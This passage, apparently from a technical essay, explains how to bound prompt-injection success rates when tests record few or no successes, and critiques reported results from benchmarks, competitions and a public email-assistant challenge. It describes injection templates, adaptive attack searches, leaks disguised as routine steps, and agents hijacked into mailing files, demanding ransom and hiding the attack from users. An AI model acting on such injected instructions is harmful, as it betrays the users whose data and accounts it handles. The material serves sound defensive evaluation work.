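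New templates can change the result even when nobody has tuned on the old ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that rewrites tool outputs to remove suspected injections, with the same instructions on every benchmark. A published AgentDojo attack never succeeded against it in the Slack environment. When they retried the failed cases with seven new templates, the success rate rose to 12.5%. For another defence, PromptArmor, it rose from 8% to 72%.

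### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a team wants 299 clean cases to support a limit of 1%, and restarts its count from zero whenever an attack succeeds. An agent with a true rate of 1% will eventually produce 299 clean cases in a row, after about 1,900 cases on average, so the team would always reach its target, however many attacks had succeeded before then.

Restarting seems more reasonable if the team repairs the agent after each successful attack, since the earlier results describe an older version. But a patch that blocks only that attack may leave the overall success rate almost unchanged. If the rate stays at 1%, each full test has about a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks, and the chance of at least one such result in ten tests is 40%.

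The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and count all of them. A team that expects to repair and retest can plan for ten attempts and divide the 5% among them. This changes the rule of three to 5.3/n and raises the number of clean cases needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 528. Each attempt should use new cases, for the same reason as in tuning. Kaur proposes registering the decision criteria publicly before testing, so readers can see whether the team followed its plan.

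### Quoting only the clean subgroup

An agent that fails a benchmark overall may still have a perfect score on part of it. If attacks succeed independently 5% of the time and the 600 cases form 20 groups of 30, about four groups will have no successes by chance. If the team chose one of these groups before testing, the upper bound on its attack success rate is 9.5%. If the team chose it because it had no successes, the Bonferroni correction for 20 groups raises the bound to 18.1%.

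Some subgroups with no successful attacks reflect a real difference. Wang and Zhang found that attacks planted in DeepSeek's stored memory succeeded in none of 24 runs, over three batches spanning 17 days, while attacks in live tool results succeeded in all eight. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The memory result gives an independent-case bound of 11.7% for that channel, but a developer who quoted it as the model's overall resistance to prompt injection would hide the channel where every attack worked.

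The team should name its subgroups before the test and publish the count for each one and the total. If a subgroup unexpectedly has no successful attacks, the team can treat that as a hypothesis and test it on new cases from the same channel.

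## What the bound says about an attacker who chooses the attack

All the bounds so far assume that future attacks come from the same population as the test cases, whether the claim is about the listed cases, new tasks and goals, or untried templates. An attacker can violate this assumption by searching for attacks that are rare in that population, even if the team has avoided every kind of selection on its own side.

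### When attacks in use differ from attacks in the test

Kaur illustrates why this assumption matters with a hypothetical agent that always follows one kind of attack and resists all others. That kind makes up one in 10,000 of the attacks from which the team draws its test cases, but 90% of the attacks the agent faces in use. A test of 600 independent cases has a 94% chance of recording no successes, even though the success rate in use is 90%. Without an assumption that links the two populations, a test with no successes therefore places no limit on the success rate in use.

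If no attack is more than w times as common in use as in the test population, the success rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test population. With w = 10, the bound of 0.5% for 600 independent cases becomes 5%. If attackers use a kind of attack that the test population lacks, no value of w satisfies this condition.

Evaluators have little data for choosing w. Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most users make ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how far the prompts are from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

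An experiment by CAISI shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A larger sample of the old attacks would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown that a new attack could succeed so much more often.

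### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose one of the 20 templates in a benchmark works on the office assistant 10% of the time and the other 19 never work. The average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who knows which template works succeeds 10% of the time. By using only that template, the attacker makes it 20 times as common as in the benchmark, so w is 20.

A clean result on 600 independent cases limits both the average success rate over the 20 templates and the success rate of the best template. The upper bound on the average is 0.5%. The upper bound on the best template is 9.5%, because if any template had a higher success rate, its own 30 cases would all fail less than 5% of the time, and the whole benchmark would come out clean at most that often. This bound needs no correction for looking at 20 templates, because a clean benchmark requires every case to fail, including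 those from the best template.

Sampling can't put an upper bound on the success rate of the best template outside the benchmark. If one template in 100,000 works every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.001%. Almost every test will miss the one that works, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time.

A bound on the average success rate limits how quickly an attacker can expect to succeed by random search. If the average over a population of attacks is below 0.5%, an attacker who draws from it independently needs more than 200 attempts on average to get a first success. An attacker who gets useful feedback, or copies a working attack from someone else, may need far fewer.

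### What a small rate permits under repetition

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. With 1,000 attempts, it rises to 99.3%. An attacker who can send emails at almost no cost can easily make that many attempts.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. In the example where one template in 20 works 10% of the time, the result of 100 attempts depends on how the attacker spends them:

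| How the attacker uses 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Picks one template at random and sends it 100 times | 5% |
| Picks a template at random for each attempt | 39% |
| Sends each of the 20 templates five times | 41% |
| Sends the working template 100 times | above 99.9% |

Repeating one randomly chosen template gives an attacker a lower chance of success than independent attempts would, because the attacker usually repeats the same failure. Trying every template on the list raises the chance slightly above that of independent attempts, because the attacker can't miss the working template by bad luck, but knowledge of the agent raises it far more.

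Defenders also create dependence between attempts. An operator who blocks a sender after one suspicious email makes that sender's later attempts less likely to succeed, and an agent that remembers earlier attacks may resist later ones better. When many people use the same agent, one working attack may succeed against many of them, so successes cluster. This clustering can raise the chance of no successes even if the average number stays the same.

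*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models repeated jailbreak attempts on harmful requests that differ in vulnerability. Each request has its own success rate per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and attempts on the same request are independent. The share of requests not yet jailbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential decline when all requests are equally vulnerable. With an average success rate of 0.5% per attempt and α = 0.1, 17% of requests are jailbroken within 100 attempts and 33% within 1,000. If every request had the same 0.5% rate, those figures would be 39% and 99%.

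The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to a prompt's text had a lower success rate than another method on the first attempt, but overtook it within 15 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at single attempts would have misjudged which method was more dangerous when attackers can try repeatedly.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They estimate α from how successes vary between requests, so an evaluator can't use the method after a test with no successes.

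The success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, which is consistent with some targets being more vulnerable than others. If every case had a 57% success rate, the attack would have succeeded in nearly all of them within 25 independent attempts, but it failed in a fifth. A beta distribution of success rates across cases that matches both averages predicts 85% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000, although two averages are too few to test whether the distribution fits.

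An attacker chooses the goal as well. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to mailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom goal can matter more than a high one on the harmless email, but the average weights both equally.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial because each probe depends on the results of earlier ones. If an expert starts with a wrong idea about the agent's weakness, the next 99 probes may only refine that idea and fail for the same reason, while another expert with a different idea might succeed within ten probes. The expert also tries to make each probe better than the last, so the probes have no single success rate for the formula to bound.

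The evaluator can instead bound the share of campaigns that succeed. If 20 experts, working separately, each make 100 probes and all fail, the upper bound is 13.9% per campaign. Treating the 2,000 probes as independent would give 0.15%, more than 90 times lower. Kaur considers treating probes as independent the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour.

One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95%, and lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns that each start afresh. Running that many is expensive, but the resulting rate includes the effects of repetition and learning, so testers don't have to guess how the probes depend on each other. The rate applies to attackers with about the same skill, time and access as the experts in the test.

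### Six thousand failed emails

In early 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack Fiu, his email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, by trying to make it leak a file of secrets. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and the secrets never leaked.

Discussing the result on his blog in June, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AI companies' efforts to train models against injections appear to be making attacks much harder. He also wrote that 6,000 failures provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The upper bound depends on what one counts as a trial:

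| Independent trial | Number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Person | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Distinct approach | Unknown: 50, for example | 5.8% |
| Attacker goal | 1 | 95% |

The number of different approaches was probably far below 6,000. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The subject lines Irarrázaval quotes include a fake emergency, compliance audit and backup reminder, all of which give Fiu a reason to cooperate. The public log on the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), lists senders and times but not the text of the emails, so outsiders can't use it to count the approaches.

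The emails also affected one another. Fiu first processed them in batches, and obvious injections at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred ordinary ones gets no such warning.

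Irarrázaval's earlier post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), covers the first 4,000 emails, from 1,600 senders. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. The skipped emails provide little information about what Fiu would have done if it had read them properly.

Participants had little chance to adapt. Fiu didn't reply to failed attempts, and hackmyclaw's rules prohibited automated mass sending and attacks by any route other than email. Irarrázaval describes the attacks he saw as mostly one-shot attempts and thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous. The challenge included hardly any such exchanges, so its results place almost no limit on how often they would succeed.

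### What attackers with feedback achieved

Attackers had far more feedback in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition with 464 participants. Participants saw the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and watched its response before trying again (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%, and at least once against each of the 13 models.

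The organisers designed 41 scenarios, four of which they used only in a pilot. The results for the remaining 37 varied widely between models:

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

At a rate of 0.5%, Fiu's 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 successes. The difference could be because Fiu ran on a newer model or because its attackers had much less feedback. Fiu also faced only one scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attempt in 24 of the 37 Arena scenarios, so a single scenario without a success is unsurprising even for a model that attackers can hijack in other scenarios.

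Attack success rates also varied by type of agent: 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. For Claude Opus 4.5, however, the rate was lower for tool use (0.6%) than for computer use (1.1%).

Dziemian and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for these averages, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for tool use. These intervals are too narrow for a claim about other attackers, because the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the activity, or nearly 4,800 attempts each. The paper also identifies five groups of almost identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If the person behind it had not entered, the measured rates for several models might have been lower.

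The competition also lets us compare average and selected attacks directly. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was at least 50% for 44 selected attacks, compared with 0.5% for all attempts.

Of the 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, 0% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark of those attacks could have recorded no successes against Opus and put an upper bound of about 1.1% on its attack success rate, assuming independence. An attacker with one of the 44 attacks that work on Opus would succeed at about 50 times that rate.

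These rates don't measure how often real attackers succeed. Participants knew more than most attackers would, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off extra filters. But a success usually also required the agent to hide the attack from the user in its final reply, so the rates are lower than they would be if every hijacking counted. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

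### What the bound can refute

The bound is still valid for the set of attacks it describes, and some attackers do resemble that set. The Fiu challenge is good evidence about another crowd of curious people who mostly send one-shot emails to the same assistant under the same conditions. If 1% of such people could make it leak the file, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all 2,000 would fail would be about two in a billion.

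A benchmark can also refute a claim of safety without resembling real attackers. The best available attack succeeds at least as often as the tested attacks do on average, so a lower limit on the average also applies to an attacker who knows which attacks work best and can choose among them. If 11 of 600 independent cases succeed, the one-sided 95% lower limit is just above 1%, which refutes a claim that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. An upper limit on the average doesn't apply to this attacker, because the best attack may succeed more often than the average.

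The evidence is even stronger when the successes share a template. If one template succeeds in all 30 of its cases and the other 19 never succeed, the average success rate is 5%. The lower confidence limit on that template's success rate is still 82% after correcting for picking it out of 20.

One confirmed success refutes the claim that no email can make an assistant leak a file, but 6,000 failed attempts can't prove it. When the claim is about a rate, successes and failures are closer in strength as evidence. Kaur considers using 520 independent prompts to test whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Seeing no successes divides the odds of the higher rate by about 1.3, and seeing exactly one multiplies them by about 1.5. If the higher rate is above about 0.13% and the lower one is half of it, no successes in a test of this size is stronger evidence than one success.

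## Reporting the result and judging published claims

A reader who sees only "0% attack success rate" can't tell whether the upper bound is 0.5% or 13.9%, or which attacks the result covers. The evaluator usually has these facts and can fit them into a short table. Many published results omit some of them, but readers can sometimes recover them from the printed percentages and the benchmark's design.

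### What to publish with the count

Suppose the team with the office assistant used each of its 20 templates in the same 30 scenarios and ran the older version of the assistant as a positive control. Its report would need these entries:

| Item | Entry for the 600-case test |
|---|---|
| Successes and trials | 0 successes in 600 runs |
| Unit of counting | One run of one test case |
| Templates, goals, user tasks and places | 20 templates in 30 scenarios, which combine three attacker goals, five user tasks and two places of injection |
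| Runs per case | One |
| Bound and method | 13.9%, the exact one-sided 95% limit with each template as one trial |
| Correlation assumed | None for the 13.9% bound; about 2% if the correlation within templates is 0.1 |
| Positive control | The older version failed in 30 of the 600 cases, all under two templates |
| Population claimed | New templates of the kind the team wrote, in these 30 scenarios |

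Evaluators shorten the third row to a single total more often than any other row. The full row lets readers calculate a bound for a claim the team didn't make. A customer worried about other attacker goals can see that the test contained only three goals, too few to support a useful bound.

The team should also name the version of the assistant, its active defences and the date of the test, and report how many user tasks the assistant completed. Readers need the results of the checks on failed attacks: how many attacks the assistant never read, what share of known successes the checker found, and how many versions of the defence the team tried. The team should also disclose whether any results come from older runs. Dinu and Zeba, for example, disclose that their results include rescored older output, and that gaps in their records rule out causal claims about their control layer.

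An even better option is to publish a file with one row per run, giving the outcome and codes for the template, goal, user task and place of injection. Readers could then group the cases however they liked, and the team wouldn't have to release the attack texts.

### One result in three wordings

The unsupported version is the one most likely to appear in an announcement:

> "None of 600 attacks succeeded, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of prompt injections work on our assistant."

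The 0.5% bound covers only fresh runs of the same 600 cases, not untried templates or attackers who adapt.

A supported version is longer:

> "No attack succeeded in 600 runs, which tested each of 20 templates in the same 30 scenarios. Counting each template as one trial, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar new templates in these scenarios is 13.9%. The bound for new runs of the same 600 cases is 0.5%. An older version of the assistant failed in 30 of these cases. We did not test attackers who adapt."

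If there is room for only one line, "0 of 600 runs, 20 templates, upper bound 13.9% for similar new templates" keeps the most important parts.

It is also possible to be too cautious:

> "Attackers can always write new prompts, so this test provides no evidence that the assistant resists prompt injection."

If a quarter of the templates the team might have written worked in at least one of the 30 scenarios, the chance that all 20 tested templates would fail in every scenario is only 0.3%. The test is therefore strong evidence against a weakness that common. It also shows that the new version does better than the old one on the listed cases. It is also overcautious to read the bound as a forecast that "about 14% of new attacks will succeed". The 13.9% is the highest rate that is still plausible after the test, and the true rate could be far lower.

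### Kaur's template and the nine disclosures

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for red-team tests that find no harmful output, which a laboratory would complete once for each model and category of harm. It covers most of the entries in the table above, including the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation and the success rate on a positive control. It also has fields for the rates the test treats as acceptable and unacceptable, the factor by which the result shifts the odds between them, and the success rates on reworded prompts and on unfamiliar families of attack. The last two would be very useful in reports on prompt injection, where a new wording can change the result completely.

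One field records the strongest claim that the result supports, chosen from a ranked list of five. The weakest is an upper bound, which any sample size allows, and the strongest is a hundredfold shift in the odds towards the acceptable rate. When the rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, the invented benchmark supports the fourth claim, a tenfold shift, if it has 600 independent trials. With 20 trials it supports only the first, because the odds of 1% against 0.5% fall by only about 10%.

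The template's treatment of clusters is less suited to injection benchmarks. It has a single field for the correlation, although test cases can share an injection template, a goal and a user task at the same time. The laboratory is supposed to estimate that correlation from the run or give an upper limit for it, but it can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, and without outside evidence the only upper limit it can give is 1.

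Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. The reporting template asks for a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations instead. The objection is technically correct, but generalized estimating equations give a standard error of zero when every attack fails, and the beta-binomial bound can be too low if the successes don't fit that model. A laboratory that follows the reporting template should also report the bound that counts attack templates as trials.

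Laboratories already have the counts that the template requires. Kaur says they have all the other required data too, but acknowledges that the success rate on an acceptable model is harder to obtain. A laboratory that has never run its attacks on a positive control would have to do so to get that rate.

Developers rarely publish even the counts. Kaur's preliminary review covers nine public documents from 2023 to May 2025, on GPT-4, GPT-4o, three generations of Claude, two of Gemini and two of Llama. Only one result in these documents had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful output, probably the Claude 2 figure of four in 328 prompts. None of the documents described how the outcomes depended on each other. The review looked at harmful output in general rather than prompt injection, and developers have published many newer documents, so it can't show what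 current system cards contain.

### Recovering counts from percentages

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training language models to ignore instructions in untrusted data. It gives two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals for its main results. Chen and colleagues calculate these by multiplying each printed percentage by the number of cases, rounding to the nearest whole number of successes, and putting the number of successes and the number of cases into the exact formula.

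This assumes that only one count rounds to the reported percentage, which is true when there are fewer than 1,000 cases and the percentage has one decimal place. On AgentDojo's 949 cases, a rate of 1.9% can only mean 18 successes. But on TaskTracker, a set of about 31,000 documents with injected instructions, 0.2% could mean anything from 47 to 77 successes.

Rounding matters most when the printed rate is zero. In a further test, the trained 70-billion-parameter model read about 11,000 news articles, each with several hidden requests to print a certain word, and the reported attack success rate was 0.0%. Any count from zero to five successes would round to that figure. If the cases are independent, the one-sided upper bound is 0.03% with no successes and 0.10% with five. Reporting the count, such as "0 of 11,000", shows which bound applies.

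The method also assumes that the percentage was computed from the stated number of cases. For the untrained Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, the paper reports 14.7%, but no count out of 949 rounds to that, because 139 successes give 14.6% and 140 give 14.8%. Perhaps some runs were missing, or the rate is an average over the four environments. The difference hardly affects the interval here, but a similar mismatch in another paper changes the bound by a factor of more than six.

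In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write suffixes that make injections more effective. They compared it with six fixed templates, two of which never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The statistical appendix gives a Wilson upper limit of 2.60% for these two templates' success rates, based on 144 pairs of user task and attacker goal. If the pairs are independent, the exact one-sided bound is 2.1%.

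The other four templates had success rates of 1.05%, 1.16%, 3.37% and 5.69% on the same model. None of these rates is possible with 144 pairs, where each success adds about 0.69 percentage points. All four fit a test of 949 pairs, with 10, 11, 32 and 54 successes. If the two zeros also come from 949 pairs, the Wilson limit is 0.40% and the exact one-sided bound is 0.32%.

That would strengthen the zeros but weaken the comparison with the learned attack. The learned attack's 12.59% rate comes from the Banking environment alone, where such attacks may work better. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on 36.57% of the Banking pairs but on 11.49% of all 949 pairs.

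### What the cases share

The 144 Banking pairs combine 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals, and each zero comes from a single template. *Learning to Inject* describes the outcomes as Poisson-binomial, which means that the pairs can have different success rates but are independent. This is reasonable for a claim about fresh runs of the same pairs. Other claims need a different sample size:

| Claim covers other | If the test had 144 pairs | If it had 949 pairs |
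|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same pairs | 2.1% | 0.32% |
| User tasks | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacker goals | 28.3% | 8.2% |
| Templates | 95% | 95% |

The uncertainty about the number of pairs doesn't affect the last row, and the paper's own results show why that row matters. During training, the attack model repeatedly produced variants of one nonsensical suffix, and Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tried the five most frequent on all 949 pairs. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one variant never succeeded, three succeeded once, and one succeeded five times. The case-level bound for the variant with no successes is 0.32%, but the variant with five had a measured rate of 0.53%.

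Repeat runs can make a small number of cases even harder to notice. The same paper tested attacks from an earlier method, RL-Hammer, on eight pairs with three random seeds each. It reports RL-Hammer's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash as "0.0 ± 0.0". The second zero is the standard deviation between seeds, so it shows only that all three seeds gave the same result. With eight pairs as the sample size, the upper bound on the success rate is 31.2%. Suffixes from the paper's own method succeeded 55.8% of the time on those eight pairs.

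#### Ten classes of 20 trials

For the leak tests in *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim wrote one web page for each of ten attack classes and tried each page 20 times. None of the 200 attempts succeeded against GPT-4o. The paper gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.9%, and the exact one-sided upper bound for 200 independent trials is 1.5%. If each class counts as one observation, the sample size is ten and the exact bound is 25.9%.

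The results for two weaker models support the second choice. Against GPT-4o-mini, one class succeeded in all 20 trials and the other nine never did. Outcomes within each class were identical, so the within-class correlation was 1 and the 200 trials gave only as much information as ten independent ones. Against Llama 3.1 8B, four classes succeeded at rates from 5% to 75%, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. If that correlation also held for GPT-4o, its 200 trials would have an effective sample size of 18 and a bound of about 15%. The correlation could differ on a more robust model, but neither result is a reason to prefer the 1.5% bound.

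The interval for GPT-4o-mini has the same problem. Twenty successes in 200 trials give a rate of 10%, with a printed upper limit of 14.9%. Counting classes instead of trials gives one success in ten and a one-sided upper limit of 39.4%. Rahman and Kim warn that their pooled rates are descriptive because each depends on the wordings they chose, a caution many benchmark papers omit.

### Zeros with a weak control

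SecAlign, the defence that Meta-SecAlign was designed to improve on, had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo. If all 949 cases are independent, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.32%. But even when there was no attack, the defended 70-billion-parameter model completed only 6.2% of the user tasks, down from 59.8% before the training.

*Meta-SecAlign* traces much of this failure to the training examples, which always placed the injection at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when it came from the user. Someone who read only the attack success rate would choose this model over Meta-SecAlign, which let 18 attacks succeed but completed 84.5% of the user tasks.

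An attack success rate can also be low because few of the attacks worked in the first place. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the Meta-SecAlign model completed none of 84 attacks, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 4.3% (two-sided) or 3.5% (one-sided). But the undefended model completed just two, so the result shows only that the defence stopped two attacks known to work.

The count of hijacked agents is much more informative. Attacks hijacked the undefended model in 17 of the 84 cases and the defended model in one, which gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the defended model's hijacking rate if the cases are independent. All 84 cases use the same two user tasks, so even with zero completed attacks, the upper bound on the rate of completed attacks for other tasks is 78%.

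Rahman and Kim used a more convincing control when they tested an 8-billion-parameter model defended with SecAlign. A standard injection succeeded in all 20 trials on the undefended model and in none on the defended one, which showed that the defence was working in their setup. Injections that disguised the leak as a routine technical step then succeeded 32.5% of the time against the defended model. Without the control, a reader might have blamed that rate on a faulty installation.

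### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

GPT-4o resisted all ten of Rahman and Kim's original pages, including one meant to influence which tool the agent used. They rewrote that page in seven ways without changing its goal. Five of the rewritten pages worked at least once, and two worked in all 20 trials. Across the seven pages, the injection succeeded in 64 of 140 trials (46%). Including the original page's 20 failed trials gives the paper's overall figure of 40%.

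Both figures are above 25.9%, the more cautious of the two bounds, but they don't disprove it. The bound covers pages that resemble random draws from the same population as the ten originals. Rahman and Kim wrote the new pages specifically to make the same leak look harmless, so those pages come from a different population. A reader who assumed the bound applied to every attack with that goal would have been badly misled.

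The rewritten pages also show why a report should include the test date. A rerun of the eight pages with the same settings produced 51 successes instead of 64. The difference is 13 successes, or eight percentage points, although the paper describes it as about 13 points. At the success rates of the first run, two runs would typically differ by about five successes, so something, such as the model version, may have changed between these two.

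Rahman and Kim rewrote their pages by hand. Automated attacks that adapt to the target's results produce the same kind of gap on identical cases:

| Model and cases | Successes with fixed attacks | Case-level upper bound | Successes with an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, 208 text tasks | 1 (0.5%) | 2.3% | 98 (47.1%) |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, 32 AgentDojo pairs | 1 (3.1%) | 14.0% | 7 (21.9%) |
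| GPT-5-nano, 949 AgentDojo pairs | about 15 (1.6%) | 2.4% | 109 (11.5%) |

The first row comes from *Meta-SecAlign*, which counts a fixed attack as successful if any of six techniques works on the task. The other two rows come from *Learning to Inject* and use the strongest of its six templates. On the 32 pairs, the other five templates never succeeded, and the paper gives each a Wilson limit of 10.72%. In every row, the adaptive attack's success rate is above the upper bound for the fixed attack. The bounds treat the cases as independent, so they are the lowest a developer could have quoted.

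The adaptive attacks had many more tries. The search in the first row ran for up to 500 steps per task and could use the model's internal gradients, which outsiders can't see in a commercial product. The learned attack could query the target up to 260 times for each pair. Each adaptive rate is therefore the share of whole searches that succeed, not the share of single attempts that do.

An experiment on GPT-5-nano helps separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of learning. The full method succeeded on 36.6% of the 144 Banking pairs. When Chen, Zhang and Tramèr removed the training and the feedback model, and just kept the best of the suffixes that the attack model proposed, the rate was still 17.4%. A developer could run this simpler search with little expense beyond the queries, and publish the result and the number of queries allowed next to the result for fixed templates.

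### Rates for commercial models

The press reported several success rates for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. We can calculate an upper bound only for the 0% rate across 129 browser scenarios, which is the 2.3% per scenario given earlier. The reports don't include the number of targets for the rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

Readers can infer only a minimum number of targets from a rounded success rate. A rate of 2.0% requires at least 49 targets, because one success in 48 would round to 2.1%. With one success in 49, the upper bound on the share of targets compromised within 15 attempts is 9.3%. With 20 successes in 1,000, the upper bound is 2.9%.

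For OpenAI and Google, *Meta-SecAlign* provides outside tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on fixed attacks. The percentages and case counts imply these results:

| Model | AgentDojo successes | Upper bound | WASP attacks completed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 949 | 0.66% | 0 of 84 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 of 949 | 3.3% | 1 of 84 | 5.5% |

These bounds assume independent cases, so they apply to fresh runs of the same attacks. The AgentDojo test used one template and repeated the user's request after each tool result, a simple defence that a customer's own agent might lack. The companies' systems may also contain filters that outsiders can't see, so the paper presents the figures as reference points, not a ranking of the underlying models.

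Neither model was robust on SEP, a set of about 9,100 text tasks. An attack on SEP succeeds if the answer shows that the model followed an injected instruction. At least one of six fixed techniques succeeded in 52.6% of the tasks for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Following an injected instruction in a text answer is usually less serious than sending money to an attacker, and developers may have trained mainly against harmful tool calls. But a system card that gave only the AgentDojo or WASP result under the heading "prompt injection" would leave out the kind of injection that succeeded most often.

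Rahman and Kim also tested the ChatGPT product, using four pages with a synthetic secret. None of the 48 valid trials leaked it. The paper's Wilson upper limit on the leak rate is 7.4%, the exact one-sided bound is about 6%, and counting pages instead of trials raises the bound to 53%. Three of the pages had worked against GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in 70% to 100% of trials, but those trials are not a good positive control because the agent in them could send the secret to an outside address. The ChatGPT test looked only for leaks in the reply, so it gives no bound on how often ChatGPT would leak a secret through a connected tool.
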